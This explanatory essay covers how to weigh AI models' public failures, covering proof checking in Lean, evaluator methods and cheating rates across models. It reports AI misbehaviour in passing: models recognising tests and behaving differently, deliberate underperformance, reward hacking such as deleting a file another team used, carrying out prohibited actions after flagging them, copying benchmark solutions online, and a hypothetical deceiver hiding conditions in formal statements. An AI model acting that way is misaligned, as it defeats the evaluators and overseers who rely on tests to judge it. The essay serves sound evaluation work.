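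The model's record matters much more when an output *fails* the check. Before the public failure, 63% of rejected answers are correct, because wrong answers are so rare that the check's false alarms outnumber the errors it catches. After the public failure, only 10% are correct. A user should therefore recheck a rejected answer before discarding it if the assistant has a good record, but can usually discard it right away if the assistant has recently failed.

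A second check of the same accuracy would raise the 99.8% to about 99.996%, but only if the two checks miss different errors. Two reviewers who rely on the same outdated textbook are likely to miss the same ones.

### When to check

If p is the probability that an output is correct, a user should accept it unchecked when

(1 − p) × loss from an undetected error < cost of checking.

In the earlier case, a check takes one minute and an undetected error wastes an hour. Before the failure, the expected loss from accepting an answer unchecked is 0.006 × 60, or about 0.4 minutes, so checking isn't worth a minute. After the failure, the expected loss is about five minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

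One failure should change the user's decision about checking only if an error costs between 12 and 168 times as much as a check. Below that range, the user should accept answers unchecked even after the failure, which is probably the case for someone asking for film recommendations. Above it, the user should have been checking all along, as should a pharmacist looking up doses.

The failure also leaves the value of a correct answer unchanged. Suppose that a correct answer saves the user 20 minutes, and that a rejected answer saves nothing because the user then does the work by hand. With the 99%-and-2% check, the average number of minutes saved per question is:

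| | Accept unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| After the failure | 13.3 | 17.0 |

The user's best choice changes from accepting answers to checking them, and the average benefit falls by two and a half minutes. Each correct answer still saves 20 minutes of work, less the minute spent checking. A user who stopped using the assistant would lose an average of 17 minutes per question.

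The simple rule assumes that a check catches every error and never rejects a correct answer. Allowing for mistakes in the check makes checking slightly less attractive, but does not change either decision here. The rule also applies to one output at a time, although each check provides evidence about the assistant as well. After 32 correct answers in a row, the chance of an error falls below 1 in 60 and the user can stop checking. Someone who will ask hundreds of questions therefore has good reason to check a little more often than the rule requires.

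### A false claim about true results

Readers can check a mathematical proof more completely than almost anything else a model produces, but even that check removes doubt only about the claim it tests.

OpenAI's false announcement of October 2025 came from a small change in wording. According to eWeek, the mathematician Mark Sellke first accurately wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil of OpenAI then called the problems "previously unsolved", in a post that Fortune (2025) also quotes, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

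The false claim was that nobody had solved the problems before. Checking the proofs would not have exposed this mistake, because the existing papers that GPT-5 found did solve the problems. A perfect proof checker should have passed all ten.

A similar dispute followed in August 2026, when OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the original announcement said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists disputed this claim for two of the ten. A result on packing spheres in high dimensions depended on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and a result in group theory combined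 ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, blamed the company's publicity and thought its mathematicians had tried to give proper credit. OpenAI corrected the wording. The dispute was about novelty and credit, and the proofs stood. Based on that batch alone, a reader should assign a probability of at most 80% to a claim by OpenAI that a problem has seen no recent progress.

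### Proofs with and without Lean

OpenAI published a much larger set of results, containing 722 papers, on 6 October 2026, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would improve its citations in future. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems and found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

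Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that formalizing the results in Lean had revealed no errors by the model, though it had exposed a few in the existing literature. If all 17 withdrawn or repaired proofs came from the results without a complete Lean proof, about one in 13 of those results needed correction in the first few days. That rate is a much better guide to the reliability of an unformalized proof from the same release than anything that happened in October 2025, because it concerns the same model and the same kind of output.

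A release in December 2026 allows an even closer comparison. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by proving that exotic spheres exist. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous changes of shape, but not under smooth ones. The papers give one argument using monopoles, a tool from mathematical physics, and another using Khovanov homology, which mathematicians developed to tell knots apart. Only the monopole argument has a complete Lean proof.

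Kim Morrison helped develop the mathematics behind the Khovanov argument and was delighted to see it used. But in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!" and invited others to help write one. The same developer released both arguments on the same date, so its reputation applies equally to both, and only the check gives a reader reason to trust the monopole proof more. That proof is enough to show that the conjecture is false, even if the Khovanov argument has a gap.

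The Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains. The six papers also argue that there are infinitely many and give the exact value of a geometric quantity for one of them, but the Lean proof does not cover these results. They deserve the trust appropriate to a careful but unformalized proof.

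### Whether the formal statement matches the question

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, warns that an error in translating the question into a formal statement can produce a theorem that is true but "off target".

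Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when formalizing it, the formal version would be false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could disprove that version in a few lines, and Lean would rightly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated problems, relies on careful human review to catch such mistakes, and its maintainers also plan to look for them with the company's AlphaProof system.

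Checking the translation usually takes far less work than checking the proof. One of the October results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. They see little room for rigging the statement.

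*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean files for the result run to 327,902 lines. The auditors read the final theorem and found that it denies a version of the conjecture adapted from the one in Mathlib. They still planned to review the definitions used inside the proof. Those definitions help explain how the model built its exotic sphere, but they affect the theorem's meaning only if they also appear in its statement. A specialist can therefore determine whether the statement is right by reading a tiny fraction of the files.

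### What the 2025 episode should still affect

An announcement of a mathematical result usually combines several claims, and the October 2025 episode bears on each to a different degree.

| Claim | How to check it | Weight of the 2025 episode |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | Run it in Lean | None |
| The formal statement matches the question | Read the statement and its definitions | A little, until a specialist has read them |
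| Nobody had solved the problem | Search the literature and ask specialists | A good deal, unless the problem is famous |
| The main ideas are new | Compare the proof with earlier papers | A good deal |
| The model needed little computing power or help | Outsiders mostly cannot | A good deal, and it lasts |

The episode showed that people at OpenAI could misdescribe what a result meant, so it gives some reason to doubt that a formal statement matches its question. It gives much more reason to doubt that a result is new, particularly since another, related mistake happened in August. Doubting novelty is reasonable for an obscure problem whose solution may be in a forgotten journal, but it makes little sense for the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, because specialists would have known if anyone had solved it.

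Claims about how a model produced its results deserve the most lasting doubt. OpenAI said the average October result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Lean cannot test that figure. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI used and a summary of the model's attempts. Readers have to trust OpenAI on most of the rest, so its record still matters.

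### Sources that aim to pass the check

The calculations above assume that 2% of wrong outputs pass the check, whichever model produced them. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, because a model that sometimes misremembers a dose has no particular tendency to choose wrong doses that a pharmacist will overlook. But a model that has learned to get false reports accepted will tend to produce ones that the check misses. Dishonesty therefore makes the check less effective, as well as making wrong outputs more likely.

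In the earlier example, a selective deceiver's next report on its own work has an 8.4% chance of being false after one lie. If the check let through only 2% of false reports, a pass would reduce that chance to 0.2%. If it let through half of them, the chance would still be 4.4%. If it let through all of them, the user would learn almost nothing from a pass. The chance would be 8.5%, slightly higher than before because the check also rejects a few true reports.

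A model can have the same effect without intending to deceive, by trying again until something passes. If each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, a model that makes 35 wrong attempts has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. A user who doesn't know about the earlier attempts will trust the final one far too much. This is why Littlewood and Wright objected to giving repaired software the same test repeatedly.

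Checks that depend on persuasion are especially weak against a source that aims to pass them. In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who disagreed with the AI adviser were only about 1.5 times as likely to come to agree with it when it was right as when it was wrong. In the example above, a correct output was 49.5 times as likely to pass the check as a wrong one. With a ratio of 1.5 in the running example, being convinced would raise reliability after the failure from 91.6% to only about 94%.

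A model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor too. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor when the model treated everything as simulated, which could have happened without Mythos 5 intending to fool it.

The objection has much less force against Lean, because Lean applies the same fixed rules to every proof, however persuasive the accompanying paper is. A dishonest source would have to exploit a bug in the software or slip in an assumption. Some of these tricks are easy to look for. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved, and Go Check Yourself's scan of the Poincaré files found neither that keyword nor any added axioms in the proof. OpenAI's August release also included files for rechecking the proofs with a separate program, according to noze.

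Deception is more likely to succeed in the translation of the original question into Lean, because a person has to check that step by reading it. To get credit for a theorem it had not proved, a source could hide a restrictive condition in an ordinary-looking definition. If the source's earlier failure was an ordinary mathematical error, a reader can reasonably rely on Lean and read the formal statement with normal care. After a proven attempt to deceive, a reader who did not write the statement should check every definition it uses, or write a new version and ask for a proof of that.

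## How evaluators can measure present behaviour apart from reputation

Evaluators, such as a testing company or a hospital's software team, want to know how a model now behaves across a kind of task, but checking one output mostly shows whether that output is right. They usually know about the model's public failures before they start, which can improve or spoil the evaluation.

### What a past failure is good for

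Evaluators can use a past failure to decide what to test. If an assistant invented a Victorian court case, they will learn more about the fault from 60 questions about old case law than from 60 about cooking.

A test is worth running only if its result could change what somebody does. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) simulated 324 collaborations in which a language model had to decide when to rely on an imperfect partner and when to check or help it, and calculated the lowest-cost choice at every step. In 32 of the scenarios, testing a partner beforehand cost more than it could save, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models ran 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 61 of those would have been useless even if testing had cost nothing. An evaluator makes the same mistake by retesting a model for a notorious failure when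 the client has already decided to drop the model.

An evaluator can also use a past failure to set the prior, as long as they state that prior openly. In the running example, they could write, "We began with an 84% probability that this model is flawed, based on one failure and a base rate of 5%." A reader who thinks the base rate is 1% can then redo the calculation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence about risk depends on opaque judgement.

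The past failure should not influence how anyone grades the new results. If it does, the score mixes the old failure with the new evidence, and readers who already know about the failure will count it again. This holds even though a model with a bad record probably does make more mistakes, so a grader who marks its unclear answers as wrong may be right more often.

### Counting one failure twice

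Suppose an invented court case has led an evaluator to put the probability that an assistant is flawed at 84%. The evaluator then includes the same question in the new test, and the assistant invents the case again. Any model that has failed a question once is likely to fail it again, whether it is sound or flawed, so the likelihood ratio for the repeat is close to 1 and the probability should stay near 84%. Treating the repeat as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would wrongly raise the odds of a flaw from 100/19 to 10,000/19, a probability of 99.8%.

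Double counting is harder to notice when some of the test questions come from old failures. Suppose Model A and Model B each fail 5% of ordinary questions. An evaluator writes a test of 100 questions, taking 20 of them from Model A's published mistakes because those are easy to find. Model A fails 12 of the 20 and Model B fails one. Each model also fails four of the other 80, so Model A fails 16% of the test and Model B fails 5%. A reader who then lowers their estimate of Model A's reliability further because of its bad press has counted the same mistakes twice.

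The evaluator can keep the 20 questions, which may be the most useful in the test. Reporting them separately from the other 80 would show that the models do equally well on ordinary questions and that Model A still makes its old mistakes.

Readers can also count a failure twice when an evaluator publishes only a conclusion. In the running example, 20 clean runs lower the probability of a flaw from 84% to 39%. A reader who doesn't realise that the 39% already includes the public failure might multiply the odds by 100 again and arrive at 98%.

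### Hiding the model's name

Graders can let a model's reputation affect their marks without meaning to. Suppose one output in ten is hard to judge. If graders fail 60% of these when they come from a notorious model and 30% when they come from a respected one, two identical models will score three percentage points apart. The obvious remedy is *blinding*, or hiding from graders which model produced each output.

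Chu and Huang cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which human and AI judges trusted identical text more when a label attributed it to a human author. This matters for evaluations because language models now do much of the grading.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted Dietvorst and colleagues' algorithm-aversion experiment for language models. They showed each model ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. One predictor got nine right and the other got five. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them. A judge with no prior view of either predictor should be about 97% sure that the one with nine correct predictions is better.

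The eight models tested in mid-2024 often bet on the algorithm even when it had done worse. In the task about students' performance, they chose it in 70% of bets, although it was the better predictor in only half. When Bo and colleagues called the two predictors "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" instead, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels were probably responsible. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six newer models in January 2026. Their fitted equations imply these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

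| Models | Better predictor was the human | Better predictor was the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The bias had mostly disappeared by 2026, and what remained was borderline significant (p = 0.06), so evaluators should not cite the 2024 figures as evidence about today's graders. But when asked directly, the 2024 models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points out of 100, which was the opposite of how they behaved. Evaluators should therefore test an AI grader with swapped labels rather than ask it whether it is impartial.

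These experiments compared humans with machines, not one AI company with another, so they support hiding developers' names only by analogy, though the precaution takes little effort.

Evaluators can hide a model's identity from the people who attack it as well as from those who grade it. In the public competitions on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests by a company that evaluates AI models, participants try to make anonymous models break their rules. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. If they had known which model was which, many would probably have concentrated on the ones with the worst reputations, and those models would have produced more failures because they received more attacks.

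Graders may still recognise a model after its name is removed, because its outputs may mention its developer or have a distinctive style. Evaluators can delete such mentions and ask graders afterwards to guess which model they were marking. If the graders guess much better than chance, the blinding failed.

Blinding removes a source of bias, but graders still make mistakes. UK AISI used a language model to check records of other models' actions and reasoning for cheating, then compared its verdicts with cases that people had identified. AISI expected the monitor to miss some cheating, so it treated the results as minimum rates. Publishing a grader's error rate in this way helps readers judge how far to trust a finding of no cheating.

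### Choosing the model, the comparisons and the questions

Before starting, evaluators should record the exact version and configuration of the model. Product names are too vague, as the GPT-4o update showed. Bo and colleagues listed dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so another team can tell which model produced their results. But one of their 2024 models was no longer available when they ran a follow-up test, and they had to substitute another. If a developer withdraws a version after a public failure, outsiders may never find out how often it would have failed.

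Running the same tests on other models shows whether the model or the test is unusual. Suppose a notorious assistant fails 6 of 60 new questions. That matches the flawed model's rate of one in ten, but if five respected assistants each fail 5 to 7 of the same questions, the questions are probably hard. The likelihood ratio of 100 for a failure applies only where a sound model fails once in 1,000 uses. On questions where sound models fail 8% of the time and flawed ones 12%, each failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

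Evaluators have to give every model in the comparison the same tools and number of attempts. OpenAI did something similar when it compared two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both models faced the same work, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the gap.

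Evaluators also need to test new variants of the question the model got wrong. Once a mistake is famous, the exact question and its correct answer appear widely online, and a developer can train the next version on them. A model that correctly counts the letters in "strawberry" may still miscount them in "cranberry". If it passes the original question but fails a third of the variants, the underlying fault remains.

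Models can also look up answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had solved some tasks in Cybench, a public set of security exercises, by finding solutions online. It identified three instances for GPT-5 and one for o3. A pass obtained this way is evidence that the agent can search, but not that it can solve the exercise itself.

New variants should keep whatever probably caused the failure and change the rest. For the invented court case, evaluators would ask the model for other obscure citations from memory rather than ask about a judgment pasted into the prompt.

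### How many clean runs are enough

In the running example, 60 clean runs on relevant new cases would change the odds of a flaw to

100/19 × (0.9 ÷ 0.999)^60 ≈ 0.01,

which is a probability of about 1%. Expected reliability rises from 91.6% to 99.8%, higher than the 99.4% from before the failure. If one of the 60 runs fails, however, the probability of a flaw is still about 53%.

The evaluator can report the new evidence without choosing a prior for the reader. A sound model has a 94% chance of getting through 60 runs without failing, and a flawed one has a 0.18% chance, so the result favours "sound" by about 524 to 1. Each reader can then apply that ratio to their own starting point:

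| Reader's probability of a flaw before the test | After 60 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 84% | 1% |
| 99% | 16% |

The calculation assumes that a model fails either once in 10 uses or once in 1,000. A model that fails once in 50 uses would have a 30% chance of passing 60 runs, so the test barely counts against that possibility. To set a limit on the failure rate without assuming particular types, evaluators can use the *rule of three*. If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

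p = 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 60 such runs, that limit is 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and if one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. At five minutes of grading per run, 60 runs take five hours and 3,000 take 250 hours.

A good model can easily fall short of this standard. The sound model in the running example fails once in 1,000 uses on average, so it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance. Failing to complete 3,000 clean runs is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad.

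The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to detect. Sixty runs are enough to tell whether an assistant has a suspected fault that would appear in a tenth of cases. A company that will use the assistant a million times needs to know about much rarer failures, and 60 runs are too few to detect them reliably. In both cases, the runs must be independent.

### Why a retested model usually looks better

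A model retested because it failed will tend to do better the second time, even if nobody has changed it. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A bad result usually reflects some bad luck as well as a real weakness, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose 100 models each have a true failure rate of 5%, and each answers 20 questions. By chance, seven or eight of them will get three or more wrong, with an average failure rate of about 16%. If an evaluator retests only those models on new questions, their average will fall to about 5%. A developer who had announced a repair between the tests could claim that it cut errors by two-thirds, even though it did nothing.

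When models differ in their underlying failure rates, the fall is smaller but still occurs. Suppose these rates average 5%, and the evaluator's beta prior has a weight of 20 questions. If a model fails 4 of 20 questions, its measured failure rate is 20%, but its expected rate on the next set is (1 + 4) ÷ (20 + 20), or 12.5%, even without any repair.

A single public failure is the extreme case, because the only use most people heard about was a failure. In the running example, an unrepaired assistant would still answer the next question correctly 91.6% of the time, so one correct answer to a similar question is very weak evidence that the developer has fixed anything.

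Evaluators can measure the effect of a repair by running the old and repaired versions on the same new set of questions. If the old version fails 12% and the repaired version fails 4%, the repair probably accounts for most of the difference. Comparing the repaired version with the incident that prompted the repair would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's replays of its Claude incidents included the original models, which gave a baseline for judging the newer ones. When the old version is no longer available, the best substitute is a set of unrepaired models that did equally badly in the first test.

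### When a model recognises the test

All these methods measure how a model behaves when someone tests it. A model may behave differently in real use if it can recognise tests, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results for GPT-6 Astra can show. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to do well on alignment tests.

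The effect on the 60-run calculation can be very large. Suppose a flawed model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails one time in ten:

| Share of tests the flawed model recognises | Probability of a flaw after 60 clean runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 75% |
| All | 85% |

Once evaluators suspect that a model recognises most of their tests, they should make the tests more realistic instead of running more of them.

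A failure in a test is often more informative than a pass, because a model trying to look good would have avoided failing. Some models fail even after noticing that they are about to break a rule. According to The Decoder, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in security exercises and then carried them out. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulated exercises, so evaluators can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every failure rate.

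Evaluators can reduce the effect of models recognising tests by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks, and by comparing runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison would miss any runs in which the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested when the questions are unfamiliar.

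### What a developer's name adds

Gray Swan published results in December 2026 that show how much versions from one developer can differ. Its reward-hacking test runs AI agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. The table shows eight of the 20 models.

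| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both come from Google. A reader who knew only that a model was Google's could not have predicted whether it would cheat in a twelfth of runs or in most. Knowing that it belonged to the Gemini 4 family would have helped more, since Faisal reports that those models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. The comparison does not show what Google changed, because the two models may differ in size and purpose as well as training.

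Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a score of 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public ones and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Neither chance nor a conflict of interest could plausibly explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%.

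The developer's name is still some evidence about an untested version. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a reader should expect less cheating from their next releases than from xAI's. But this prior should have a low weight, because versions from the same developer vary so much. Suppose a reader expects a new Google model to cheat in 25% of runs and gives that expectation the same weight as four independent runs. If the model then cheats in 10 of 125 independent runs, the estimate falls to 8.5%, only half a percentage point above the measured 8.0%. Even if the runs repeat the same scenarios and provide only as much evidence as 25 independent runs, the estimate is about 10%.

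A reputation for one kind of behaviour, good or bad, is a poor guide to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But test results do little to replace a developer's record on matters that outsiders can't measure, such as how promptly it reports failures.

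Someone who avoided all of Google's models because of Gemini 3.8 Flash might have chosen Claude Opus 5, which cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon.
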